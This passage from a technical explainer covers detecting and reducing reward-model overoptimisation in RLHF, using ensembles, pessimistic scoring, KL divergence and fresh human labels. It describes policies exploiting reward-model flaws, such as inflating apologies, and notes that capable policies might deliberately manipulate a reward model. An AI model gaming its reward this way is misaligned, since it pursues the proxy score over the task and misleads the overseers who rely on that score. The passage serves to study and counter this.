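Engineers using a separate reward model can at least watch the proxy reward on the policy's own answers. With a direct method, they have to sample answers at several points during training and get them judged. The test is therefore just as necessary here, and should begin well before the first pass through the data ends.

### Ensembles as a warning and a remedy

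An ensemble of reward models can help detect over-optimisation without a reference reward. If the models give similar scores to the starting policy's answers but increasingly different scores to those of later versions, optimisation has probably moved beyond what the models learned from the comparisons. The team could record this disagreement at every step and collect human judgements where it begins to rise.

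Engineers can also optimise against a cautious combination of the ensemble members' scores, such as the minimum. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary good answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and an odd one 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The odd answer has the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0, because one model overrates it. But its lowest score is only 0.1, against 0.9 for the good answer, so the good answer ranks higher by the minimum. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average is a less drastic way to get the same ranking.

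*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied this remedy in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. Gui and colleagues say the benefit is limited to some kinds of overoptimisation, as one would expect when members share mistakes. Caution may also lower the score of an excellent but unusual answer, because members may disagree about that too.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar pessimism to best-of-n. Its formal analysis covers reward models whose errors occur only on features outside their training data, the case that most favours distrusting unfamiliar answers.

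### What the curves leave out

Cost is the most obvious limit. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) say that a full training run is the gold standard for testing a reward model but is prohibitively expensive. A team choosing between ten reward models will have to reject most of them using cheaper tests, and may manage only one training run for each of the rest. A single run doesn't show how much the peak would move if the team trained again.

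The reference reward can also be wrong. In the riddle from Gao and colleagues' experiment, it scored the wrong answer, about potholes, above the right one, "A sponge", so the move from right to wrong appeared on the curve as an improvement. One such error hardly matters, but if the proxy and the reference share a mistaken preference, both curves will rise as the policy exploits it, which can hide overoptimisation completely. Mathematics avoids this problem because answers can be checked, but we can learn little from it about optimising for tact or honesty.

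KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Suppose a policy begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and training raises this to 100%. Even if the answers are otherwise unchanged, the KL divergence is at least ln 100, or 4.6, which is about what the formula gives for best-of-270. Conversely, a small change aimed at a few important answers may do great harm at a low KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that policy gradient training used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the KL divergence at which one method peaks does not predict where the other will peak. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the reference reward against the proxy reward, although policy gradient training reached a higher peak.

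Even with the same proxy, how much reference reward is lost depends on the optimisation method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact example with five possible answers and a starting reference reward of 0.31. Changing the answers' probabilities freely raised the reference reward to about 0.67, but the reward then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting tried. With best-of-n, it peaked at 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10. With a restricted method, which stood in for changing the prompt, it ended at 0.60. When the proxy was different, however, the restricted method also exploited the flaw, and the reference reward ended at 0.04.

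A curve therefore applies to one combination of reward model, policy and method. The older fits need particular care because Gao and colleagues expected them to fail for policies that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their GPT-3 models could not do.

### Adding fresh human judgements

People can catch problems that both the proxy and the reference miss. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If the reference also scored apologies highly, the curves would show no problem while the policy apologised more and more. Someone reading 20 answers from late in training would probably notice.

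To limit labelling costs, the team can use a public reward model, preferably one trained on different comparisons, to find roughly where the peak is, and then collect its labels there. Comparing the version at the suspected peak directly with the final one is more efficient than comparing each with the starting policy. With 400 prompts, the direct comparison has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Two separate comparisons of 400 would take twice as many labels, and the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of about 3.4 points.

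Suppose people prefer the earlier version in 57% of the 400 comparisons. This is almost three standard errors above 50%, so training probably went on too long. Labelling errors also pull the result towards 50%, and correcting for the estimated error rate of 15.4% gives about 60%. If the team suspects that its labellers favour longer responses, experts should judge some of the same pairs.

The new labels can also help to train the next reward model, because they cover the kinds of answer that the last one scored wrongly. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × ln k to the reward. In the earlier policy gradient example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, retraining once, halfway to the old peak, would add 0.94 to the reward of 1.36. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances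 d add up across stages, neither of which they tested. The team would need to keep some of the new labels out of training to find out whether its second reward model withstands more optimisation than the first.
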